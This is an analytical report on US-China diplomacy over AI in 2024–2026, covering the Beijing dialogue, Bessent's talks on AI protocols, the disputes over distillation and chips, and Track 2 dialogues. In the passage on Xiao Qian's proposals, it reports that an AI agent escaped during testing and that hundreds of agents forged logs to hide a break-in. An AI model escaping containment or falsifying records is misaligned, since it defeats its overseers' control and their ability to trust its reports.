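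Still, the feature has one paragraph on AI safety and three on trade. The subject had also shifted to safety from AI and technology cooperation, which CCTV had announced as the topic. The participants may have talked mostly about risks, or the reporters may have had one good quotation about safety and written an introduction to suit it.

The record of the 2024 round has changed in a similar way. At the time, Xinhua's readout reported agreement that the two countries should deepen cooperation in several fields, including AI. The China News Service now says the participants discussed these fields. They may well have, but a list of fields in which countries should cooperate is weak evidence that the participants discussed each one.

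### Two meanings of "AI cooperation"

Cooperation in AI can mean working together on uses of the technology. For example, a hospital in Shanghai and one in Boston might together train a system to find tumours in scans. They would have to exchange medical data and software, and the Shanghai hospital might want advanced chips that US export controls restrict.

Cooperation can also mean managing risks together. For example, the two governments might agree to warn each other when criminals use AI to hack into banks. Neither would have to give the other chips, but each would have to reveal something about the weaknesses of its own banks. An American official who opposed the hospital project because it passed technology to China could still support the warnings.

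All the American statements on AI that give any detail are about risks. Xinhua reported that "the U.S. side" told Wang Huning that both countries should guard against "risks such as those posed by artificial intelligence". The Chinese wording is blunter and literally means "guard against risks such as AI". In his reported remarks, Wang called for practical cooperation "across various fields" and did not mention AI.

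Cox gave the most specific example. China Daily quotes him as saying "There are many things with AI that we can agree on", and reports that he mentioned the need to stop AI from harming children. Hardly anyone in either country would disagree, but Washington and Beijing could both accept the point without ever working together, because each can protect children largely by regulating the companies that operate on its own territory. Xinhua's feature omits the example and reports only that Cox wants the two countries to find more common ground in AI, food security and trade.

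Gu's suggestion would require more of both governments. According to the feature, Gu said AI misuse creates global risks, so the US and China should build AI safety guardrails and a defence mechanism together. Guardrails are limits that stop people from using an AI system for harm, such as a refusal to help plan a cyberattack.

There is a good argument for doing this jointly. If only American or only Chinese companies block such requests, an attacker can switch to a model from the other country. Xinhua quotes Gu making a more general argument, that each country has strengths in this area and that they can both gain and benefit the world only if they cooperate.

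Xinhua does not explain what the defence mechanism would be. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Gu could have had in mind anything from shared tests of AI models to joint work against hackers. Xinhua also does not make clear whether Gu and Cox each made their remarks in the closed session or to a reporter afterwards.

Cooperation on uses of AI appears mainly in Xinhua's own wording. Its feature lists "tapping the potential for cooperation" in AI and health care among the topics participants discussed, between opposition to decoupling and an open environment for trade and investment. That placement makes AI look like a field for business and research. But the feature lists AI and health care as two separate fields, and no account reports that anyone proposed a joint project on AI in medicine, farming or industry. Sun Qiang, the health official who spoke of low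 sensitivity and high return, was describing health care. Nobody is reported to have described AI that way in 2026, although a Chinese scholar had called it one of the "less politically sensitive" subjects two years earlier.

The agenda wording allows both readings. AI cooperation appears next to "technology", which suggests joint research, but the other half of the same agenda item is "international and regional affairs", which suggests rules and risks. This ambiguity is convenient for a joint event because Chinese hosts who object to the chip controls can present AI as an ordinary field of cooperation, like trade, while American guests can accept the item with only the risks in mind. There is no evidence that the organisers chose the words for this reason, and agendas are often vague because nobody has worked out the details.

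### Did Liu Haixing mention AI?

The two fullest accounts of Liu's speech, by Feng and by China Daily, do not mention AI. Liu listed seven fields for more cooperation, and AI was not among them.

Four of the seven, including trade and health, also appear in Xinhua's joint summary, which adds AI and food security. The Chinese hosts clearly had no objection to AI as a subject, since it was on CCTV's agenda before anyone had spoken that day and had been in the 2024 readout. So although Cox named both additions, the Americans were not necessarily the ones who put AI into the summary.

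Liu also called on the two countries to address global challenges together, a phrase that could cover AI. Wang Yiwei, one of the outside commentators, counts AI safety among global issues, but nothing published shows that Liu meant to include AI.

The full speech is not public, so Liu may have mentioned AI and both outlets left it out. This seems unlikely, because AI was on the dialogue's agenda and both had good reason to report any mention of it. The simplest explanation is that Liu was repeating the fields Xi had listed in May, which did not include AI. The omission is therefore weak evidence of how much Beijing cares about AI, but it does mean there is no public record of the most senior Chinese speaker taking a position on the subject.

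The other Chinese participants Xinhua quotes spoke about health, music, sport or the relationship in general. Someone on the Chinese side may have answered Gu in the closed session. Xinhua mentions officials from "relevant" government departments but does not name them, so it is unclear whether any came from a body that writes China's AI rules.

### Comments from outside the room

Chinese commentators said more about AI than the Chinese participants did, at least in print. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Feng that discussions on AI at the dialogue "could help the two sides identify shared interests" despite friction between them and technological challenges. Zhou thought this might open the way to practical cooperation and prepare later work. Zhou was expressing hopes for the talks, in comments published that evening, and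 did not report that the participants had found any shared interest.

Wang Yiwei, the Renmin University professor who also discussed the Thucydides Trap with Feng, recommended that the two countries establish regular cooperation mechanisms on climate change, public health, food security and AI safety. Regular mechanisms would be a real step, since officials would have to meet on a schedule and account for what they had done since the last meeting. But this was a professor's advice, and Feng does not identify either Wang or Zhou as a participant. Because Feng places their comments between and after passages from Liu's speech, a hurried reader could think that Liu had proposed regular talks on AI safety.

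Su Hao, a Renmin University scholar, told the China News Service that the four agenda items showed the dialogue moving from "keeping in touch" to "looking for cooperation". AI is weak evidence for this shift, because Xinhua had already listed it as a field for cooperation in 2024. The smaller change since then is that two Americans have publicly named a particular harm they want to prevent.

### What is missing

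Gu's suggestion is the closest thing to a proposal on AI in the Chinese and English reports from 24 to 27 August. Xinhua introduces it with *jianyi*, the word CCTV used for the "concrete proposals" of earlier rounds. But the published version does not specify which institution would build the guardrails or the defence mechanism, which kind of misuse they should stop first, or by what date work should start.

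The reports also mention no working group, document or follow-up meeting on AI. They name no AI company or laboratory from either country, and identify no one as an AI specialist. Xinhua gives Gu's post at the Asia Society but not Gu's field. By contrast, the president of an association of American companies was there to speak about trade, and the deputy head of a national research centre was there to speak about health.

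The published remarks also don't cover some of the hardest subjects in AI, including military uses and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Gu and Cox were both worried about harm that can occur while operators still control the system. Even if the two governments agreed on those harms, they would not have settled what either should do, or whom it should call, if its own developers could no longer stop a system they had built.

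## Why was AI on the agenda?

Xi and Trump agreed at their May 2026 summit that their governments would start talks on AI, but those talks had not begun by late August. The Beijing dialogue was about putting the summit into practice, so AI was an obvious topic. The two governments had held formal talks on AI only once before, in 2024, and had achieved little.

### Geneva, May 2024

At their summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi affirmed that experts from both governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first of these talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technologies, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department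 for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

Both governments called the talks constructive, but each complained about the other in its readout. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) says that the US "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, says that China took a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI, and that the United Nations should play the leading role in governing AI.

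Watson did not say what misuse she meant. Keaten and Chan (2024), in their Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, mention China's camera surveillance of its citizens and some American lawmakers' fear that Beijing could spread political deepfakes. The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret because Beijing had already protested against the chip controls. Keaten and Chan add that a leading role for the UN could sideline the US.

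The meeting produced no agreement. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, blames mismatched expectations. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs also read the Chinese line-up as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

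The lists of delegates support this only in part. The head of the Chinese delegation was a specialist in relations with America, but China's science and industry ministries also took part. The two leading Americans were officials who handled technology as a national security issue. Who led the Chinese delegation and what it wanted probably mattered more than any shortage of people who understood AI.

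### Two years without talks

In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing for talks with Wang Yi. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Beijing Review's *Candid, Substantive, Constructive* (2024). At the same meeting, Wang asked the US to stop suppressing China in science and technology.

The second round never took place. The two governments had agreed to it without setting a date, and Biden had less than five months left in office. They also still disagreed, as they had in Geneva, about what the talks were for. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks during the rest of Biden's term or the first year of Trump's new one.

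By early 2026 some well-connected Chinese figures were asking for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at Davos in January. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Both appeals appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter that follows AI safety in China.

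The subject became more urgent in April, when Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Mythos. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Mythos showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Singer writes that Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5, found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A criminal with such a model could look for a way into a bank's payment system without hiring a skilled hacker.

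This helps explain why the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took charge of AI talks with China. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that he met the head of the US central bank and the chiefs of major banks in April. The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest banks to repair weaknesses in their software. Beijing, however, could not examine the model, Mythos. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to it, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

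### The agreement of May 2026

During the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for best practices in AI to stop "non-state" actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 14 May). He later ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

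Beijing commented on 19 May, after Trump had gone home. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had confirmed Bessent's account. Guo did confirm that there would be talks, but the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, shows that he described them quite differently:

| | Guo Jiakun | Scott Bessent |
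|---|---|---|
| What the presidents agreed | "to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" | Talks on "AI protocols" |
| Purpose | Promote AI's development and improve its governance, for "the common welfare of the international community" | Keep powerful models away from non-state actors |
| Standing of the two countries | "two leading AI powers" | Two "AI superpowers", with America "the undisputed leader in the world" |
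| Start | No date | Possibly within four to eight weeks |

Guo's wording is much broader. It would cover a Chinese proposal to help poorer countries use AI, while Bessent's description would not. An American proposal that companies should never publish their most powerful models would suit Bessent's purpose, but it could do the most harm to the many Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

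Bessent's timetable would have put the first meeting between mid-June and mid-July. That period passed without one.

### What Washington wanted

Bessent gave two aims. The first was to stop powerful models from reaching criminals and terrorists. The second was to keep America ahead of China, which he called "of utmost importance". He told CNBC that China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading.

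This makes sense as a negotiating position, since the country with the stronger models has more to offer and more influence over the rules. But Bessent went further, saying the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "then roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted China to accept rules Americans had already written.

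Other Americans saw the talks as a way to learn about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued this in July at an Asia Society event in San Francisco, less than seven weeks before the Society co-hosted the Beijing dialogue. Chow quotes her calling dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She said that by talking, Americans could find out where China was going with AI and what had succeeded or failed. If they stopped, they would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument supports holding talks even if they produce no agreement, but Chinese officials who heard it would have had reason to say less.

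Some members of Congress had doubts about discussing AI with China, but opinion did not split along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican senator, told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss common limits because both were innovators in AI and both faced threats from it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Blumenthal's worry would apply mainly to talks in which experts compared how their models work, since a warning about a cyberattack in progress need not reveal how a company built its model.

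### What Beijing wanted

Beijing's aims are harder to establish. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) writes that the Chinese government had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives, which left Americans to shape much of the discussion. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, and her article appeared in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 31 August, six days after the dialogue. Most other evidence of Beijing's aims comes from scholars, unnamed sources and general statements by officials.

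Safety was one aim, and decent evidence suggests Beijing took it seriously. In July Xi spent a quarter of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on safety, calling for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI that stays under human control. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Singer, who criticised China's approach in Geneva, thinks it has since changed. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found their results similar to those of his own company.

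Chinese scholars also linked AI to the wider US-China relationship. In an essay on 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, named AI as an area where the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability", a phrase Xi announced the next day. The institute argued that only China and the US had the resources to lead the world towards effective rules, and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. The phrase was the theme of the August dialogue.

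Beijing also wanted equal standing. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote on the day of Bessent's interview that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the US had defined alone. She wanted both sides to exchange test methods and incident reports, and warned against using AI security as a pretext to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). These demands conflicted with Bessent's plan to spread American practices.

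The third aim, relief from export controls, was explicit in Geneva but less visible in 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing's priorities for the talks included Mythos, how the US would control the release of later models, and whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models. The article does not list chips among these priorities. Beijing still cared about chips, but it could also raise them in trade talks. Lawder reports that around the time of the May summit Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

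An unnamed source in the same Reuters report said China wanted technical discussion and "real engagement", not political talks. In Singer's account of 2024, it was the Americans who wanted a technical conversation.

The scholars disagreed on how much the talks should cover. Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, proposed a long list of topics, from terrorist misuse and runaway AI agents to employment and climate change. Xiao argued in May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and that the two sides should choose narrow issues where they clearly shared the risk.

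In her August article, she turned this into an agenda. She thought the best chance of early results lay in preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, for example by agreeing which infrastructure AI-assisted hackers must never attack. She also proposed a joint technical group on AI system failures, which would compare testing methods and ways of reporting incidents. She thought the effects of AI on society, including the protection of children, might be the least politically sensitive subject. The two Americans, Gu Minde and Christopher Nixon Cox, had spoken in Beijing about misuse and children, subjects that a leading Chinese specialist thus also considered promising.

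Xiao also wanted each government to name emergency contacts. She warned that when trust is low, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack, and might have little time to check. She cited an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped to contain it. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report of 5 September, describes later findings that nearly 700 agents took part in the July break-in and forged logs to hide what they had done.

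### The disputes of summer 2026

While both governments prepared for talks on shared risks, each was also taking steps against the other's technology. Washington still restricted the most advanced chips, but according to AsiaOne, it avoided raising tensions by delaying the addition of more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. The companies included the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

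The sharpest dispute specifically about AI concerned distillation, or training one model on the output of another. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to teach a cheaper model to respond in a similar way. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, as The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports. When reporters asked in April about an American accusation over AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

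The accusations became more specific in the summer. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to help create its own model, K3. Xiao writes that K3 had shocked Silicon Valley because it came so close to the best American models. On 21 July Bessent claimed that "watermarks" of American models were appearing in many Chinese ones, which he called unacceptable. A watermark here is a hidden pattern in a model's output that can survive in another model trained on that output. According to Xiao, Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

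China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and of seeking AI hegemony. It gave its fullest answer two weeks after the dialogue, in a statement that Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The comparison with American companies is weaker than it sounds, because a company that releases an open model invites others to build on it, while Anthropic keeps Fable proprietary. The general defence of distillation also does not settle whether Moonshot did what Kratsios alleged.

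The distrust was mutual. The US government restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of network-connected power inverters, citing cybersecurity. A Chinese national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao feared that such moves would lead to a cycle of escalation and undermine the talks.

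Chinese technology came up again on 24 August, the day before the dialogue, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a US official's social media post. Some Chinese coverage of the exchange appeared only on the 25th. According to the reporter, the official alleged that high-risk technology from Chinese companies created dangers of espionage, cyberattacks and network disruption, and urged US partners across the Western Hemisphere to change suppliers quickly.

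The spokesperson, Lin Jian, rejected the allegations as "blatant tech-bullying and unilateral coercion", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 24, 2026*. Lin said Chinese companies obeyed local laws and were reliable suppliers. Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026) quotes Lin as saying that the US itself had long engaged in "tapping, surveillance, and cyber-attacks" in Latin America and the Caribbean.

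Neither the question nor the answer mentioned AI models, so this was a dispute about who supplies other countries' networks. Lin did talk about AI the next day, during the dialogue. Asked about robots and foreign restrictions on Chinese technology, Lin said that China was ready to continue cooperating on AI with all countries and did not seek "exclusive control", as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 25, 2026* records.

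### Should the chip dispute stay out of safety talks?

Singer argues that Washington should keep the two apart and, as it did in 2024, reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would loosen export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. One good reason is that such a deal would be hard to enforce. A Chinese laboratory could quietly stop running the safety tests it had promised, and the US could not take back chips it had already delivered.

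Singer wants narrow talks about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. Experts could compare ways of organising red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They should not share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger, or prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data. With these limits, he thinks the two countries could work on safety while still competing in AI.

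Xiao doubts that safety talks can be insulated in this way. She writes that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political, so official talks need some minimum of trust. She advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. After the Geneva talks, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, also called it "impossible to fully compartmentalise" AI from the rest of the relationship.

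Singer and Xiao disagree less than they seem to. Xiao does not ask Washington to sell more chips, and Singer's case against a trade does not require new sanctions in the week before a meeting. Washington could refuse to bargain over chips and still time its other measures carefully, as it seems to have done with the blacklist. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip controls out of the talks in September.

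Open-weight models are a harder case for Singer. Suppose a Chinese company plans to publish a model that can hack as well as Mythos. Washington could threaten to ban it and call the ban a safety measure, since criminals anywhere could download the model. The company would still lose customers, so Beijing could call the ban protectionism. Negotiators could leave chips to the trade talks, but if they left this model there too, they would drop the risk that Bessent wanted to discuss.

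The two sides had some room for agreement even here. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models, because Mythos had made them worry about hacking. Such limits would serve Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals, and Beijing could adopt them as its own policy without appearing to give in to American pressure.

### How far had preparations got by 25 August?

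Plans for the official AI dialogue between the two governments were still at an early stage. In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to the US on 24 September, and four of them said Bessent would lead the American side. The governments had not fixed the dates, place, agenda or other participants. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected a modest first meeting that might try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

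One source said that Chinese authorities would take another month to decide which ministries would send officials. That month ended just before the Track 1.5 dialogue, but the decision seems to have taken longer. On 5 September, Reuters was still naming both He Lifeng, a vice premier, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who coordinates technology policy, as possible leaders of the Chinese side.

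On 25 August, the Chinese government was probably still deciding what it wanted from the official talks and whom to send. A suggestion from an American guest could have been useful at that point, but the guests could not offer much in return because the US government had not settled the agenda either.

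## Have unofficial US-China talks on AI changed anything?

When the Asia Society's guests met in Beijing, other Americans and Chinese had been holding talks on AI for almost seven years. In a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel cites a count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. People involved in the talks credit them with a lot, including the first joint statement on AI risks by an American and a Chinese president. The public record supports a smaller claim, that the talks have produced definitions and proposals governments could use and may have made official contact easier. There is little evidence from outside the talks that they changed a government's decision.

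### How could private talks reach a government?

Unofficial talks could help official negotiators by clarifying definitions. Beijing calls a weapon autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can switch it off once it is running, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons and still build nearly everything Americans would call autonomous weapons. If two delegations agreed on a ban without noticing this difference, each would later accuse the other of cheating. Experts who had already found the difference could warn them. If negotiators used a glossary the experts wrote, or an official said it had prevented a mistake, that would be good evidence that this had happened.

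Experts can also test a proposal before a government publicly backs it. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from one military dialogue, in which a weapon from one invented country kills a pilot from another. The weapon's owners say that the algorithm made a mistake. The participants realised that nobody would believe this unless the owners had already done extensive work on safety and openness, so they began drafting standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. If details from such a draft later appeared in an official text, that would be good evidence of influence. A general resemblance would prove little, because officials could easily think of a measure such as a hotline on their own.

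The effects of personal contacts are harder to trace. An American who has had dinner with the same Chinese expert every year since 2019 might get an honest answer by phone in a crisis. The evidence would be an official's account of such a call, and such accounts tend to come out years later, if at all.

Participants can also brief officials or take government jobs. The American members of the group in DefenseScoop's report met Pentagon officials before their session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior official, described the usual method as talking to old colleagues "over a beer". A briefing shows that information reached the government, but an official would have to say what the government did differently as a result to show that it made a difference.

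The best-known Americans in the AI dialogues moved the other way, from government into the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general in the Thailand group, was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre. People like him can get officials in Washington to listen, but they may also bring the government's existing ideas into the talks, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

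The best documented of these dialogues grew out of a July 2019 forum in Beijing, where Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying, the centre's chair, about starting a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled this at an online event in January 2025, and Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

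The teams first met in Beijing that October and again in Munich in February 2020, before the pandemic forced them online. Since then they have mostly met in third countries. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl (2024) name two funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which belongs to Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Ryan Hass directs Brookings' China centre, and Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, ran policy at the Pentagon early in Biden's term.

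For the first few years the two sides published little. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks this reduced the pressure on them, and he rates the memos from the early rounds especially highly. In these memos, which the teams exchanged before they met, each team described how it thought AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China's military does not understand how its AI can go wrong, they will expect it to skip safeguards, which gives them a reason to rush their own systems. A Chinese memo that describes the failures correctly weakens that reason.

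Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so that both teams had to work on a problem neither wanted. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, remembered that almost everyone in these exercises stressed the need for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the system's actions.

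The teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. They started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and compared the definitions that the two governments' agencies had published rather than writing joint ones. An American negotiator can use the glossary to check what a Chinese counterpart is likely to mean by a term. Members of both teams, including Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also wrote a paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

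More than 30 people attended the 13th round in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), it focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. The centre has not explained the tiers, but such schemes usually require stricter measures in more dangerous cases. For instance, a navigation error in a supply truck might require a repair and a report, while a fault in a missile-warning system might require an immediate message to the other country.

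The teams used scenarios to work out what each side means by "loss of control". They also ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The group had started by discussing weapons, so this was a change of subject. In January 2025 Hass had remarked that the Chinese members seemed more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in all areas. One of them, Lu, said at the same event that current methods would not lead to it, but ten months later both teams were discussing how AI might escape control.

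### Two other dialogues

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a Beijing body for unofficial diplomacy, runs a dialogue with Americans, but its notices name no American institution as a partner. They name only two co-chairs: Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The two men led what the institute calls a "rotating set of leaders" from government and business.

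The second meeting took place by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), and the third in February 2025. The unusually well-connected Chinese side included a former ambassador to Washington, a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet, a specialist in AI ethics and a senior vice president of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies. The 2025 meeting was about current risks and "proposed recommendations", but CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025) includes no recommendations. It reports only that both sides thought AI governance important and wanted to keep talking, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government took up any of their ideas.

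The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, does publish its recommendations. It runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, and the eighth round met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The participants, who included former officials, scholars and people from industry, agreed on a text for their governments, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). On AI, they recommended that the two countries should:

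- agree on norms for advanced AI, for example that neither will launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- support global AI summits and promote "red lines" for AI safety, at the United Nations and elsewhere
- start official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on compatible ways of testing models
- consider joint research in less sensitive fields such as health care, biotechnology and green technology
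- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI laboratories and safety experts, protected from disputes between the governments
- discuss the data that developers use to train models, including copyright and synthetic data, which computers generate

The proposal on testing is more modest than a common safety standard. For example, if an American laboratory had a test for whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, Chinese experts would be able to run the same test and interpret the score, but each government would still decide for itself what score was too high. The participants thought this was a realistic near-term goal.

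They also warned that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, does not match what Americans mean by "AI security", which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The dialogue has covered AI since at least December 2023, when the text from its Suzhou round listed rules for the risks of frontier models as a possible area for cooperation. The October 2024 text from Washington covered AI alongside chips and electric cars. Because these texts are dated, readers can compare them with what governments did later.

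### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the same principle, so the statement is the best test of whether unofficial talks matter.

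In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials describe how the idea became US policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested a public commitment that year and remembers Pentagon staff finding the idea "weird". The commitment went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, and Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. Pranay Vaddi, who was in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, says Washington then spent a couple of years trying to get a matching statement from China.

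The unofficial record on nuclear weapons starts in April 2024, seven months before Lima, when Hass and Kahl reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use them. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Its Third Session of CHINA-U.S. AI Security Dialogue* (2020) reports that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed in October 2020 that humans should always supervise autonomous decisions by AI, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. The teams may have reached the understanding on nuclear weapons much earlier than 2024, since Schneider recalls that her first attempt at scenarios included nuclear use.

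China did not agree for months after that article appeared. By that summer, the White House had disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media. Fortune (2024) reported that in September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China declined to sign a declaration calling for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted the sentence in Lima.

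The strongest claims about the dialogue's part in the presidents' agreement come from those furthest from the talks. Kahl said in January 2025 that the teams had agreed on the principle and were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed it, which leaves open whether one led to the other. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and says that five years of the dialogue laid the "groundwork" for the decision. Forrest, who funded the dialogue, told the January event that progress had come from the glossary. The Geraldton Guardian, a newspaper in his home state of Western Australia, then reported that the talks had "resulted in" the agreement.

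Forrest's version is the easiest to doubt. By the time the teams published the glossary in August 2024, the two governments had probably been negotiating for most of a year. None of the glossary's first six terms was specifically about nuclear weapons.

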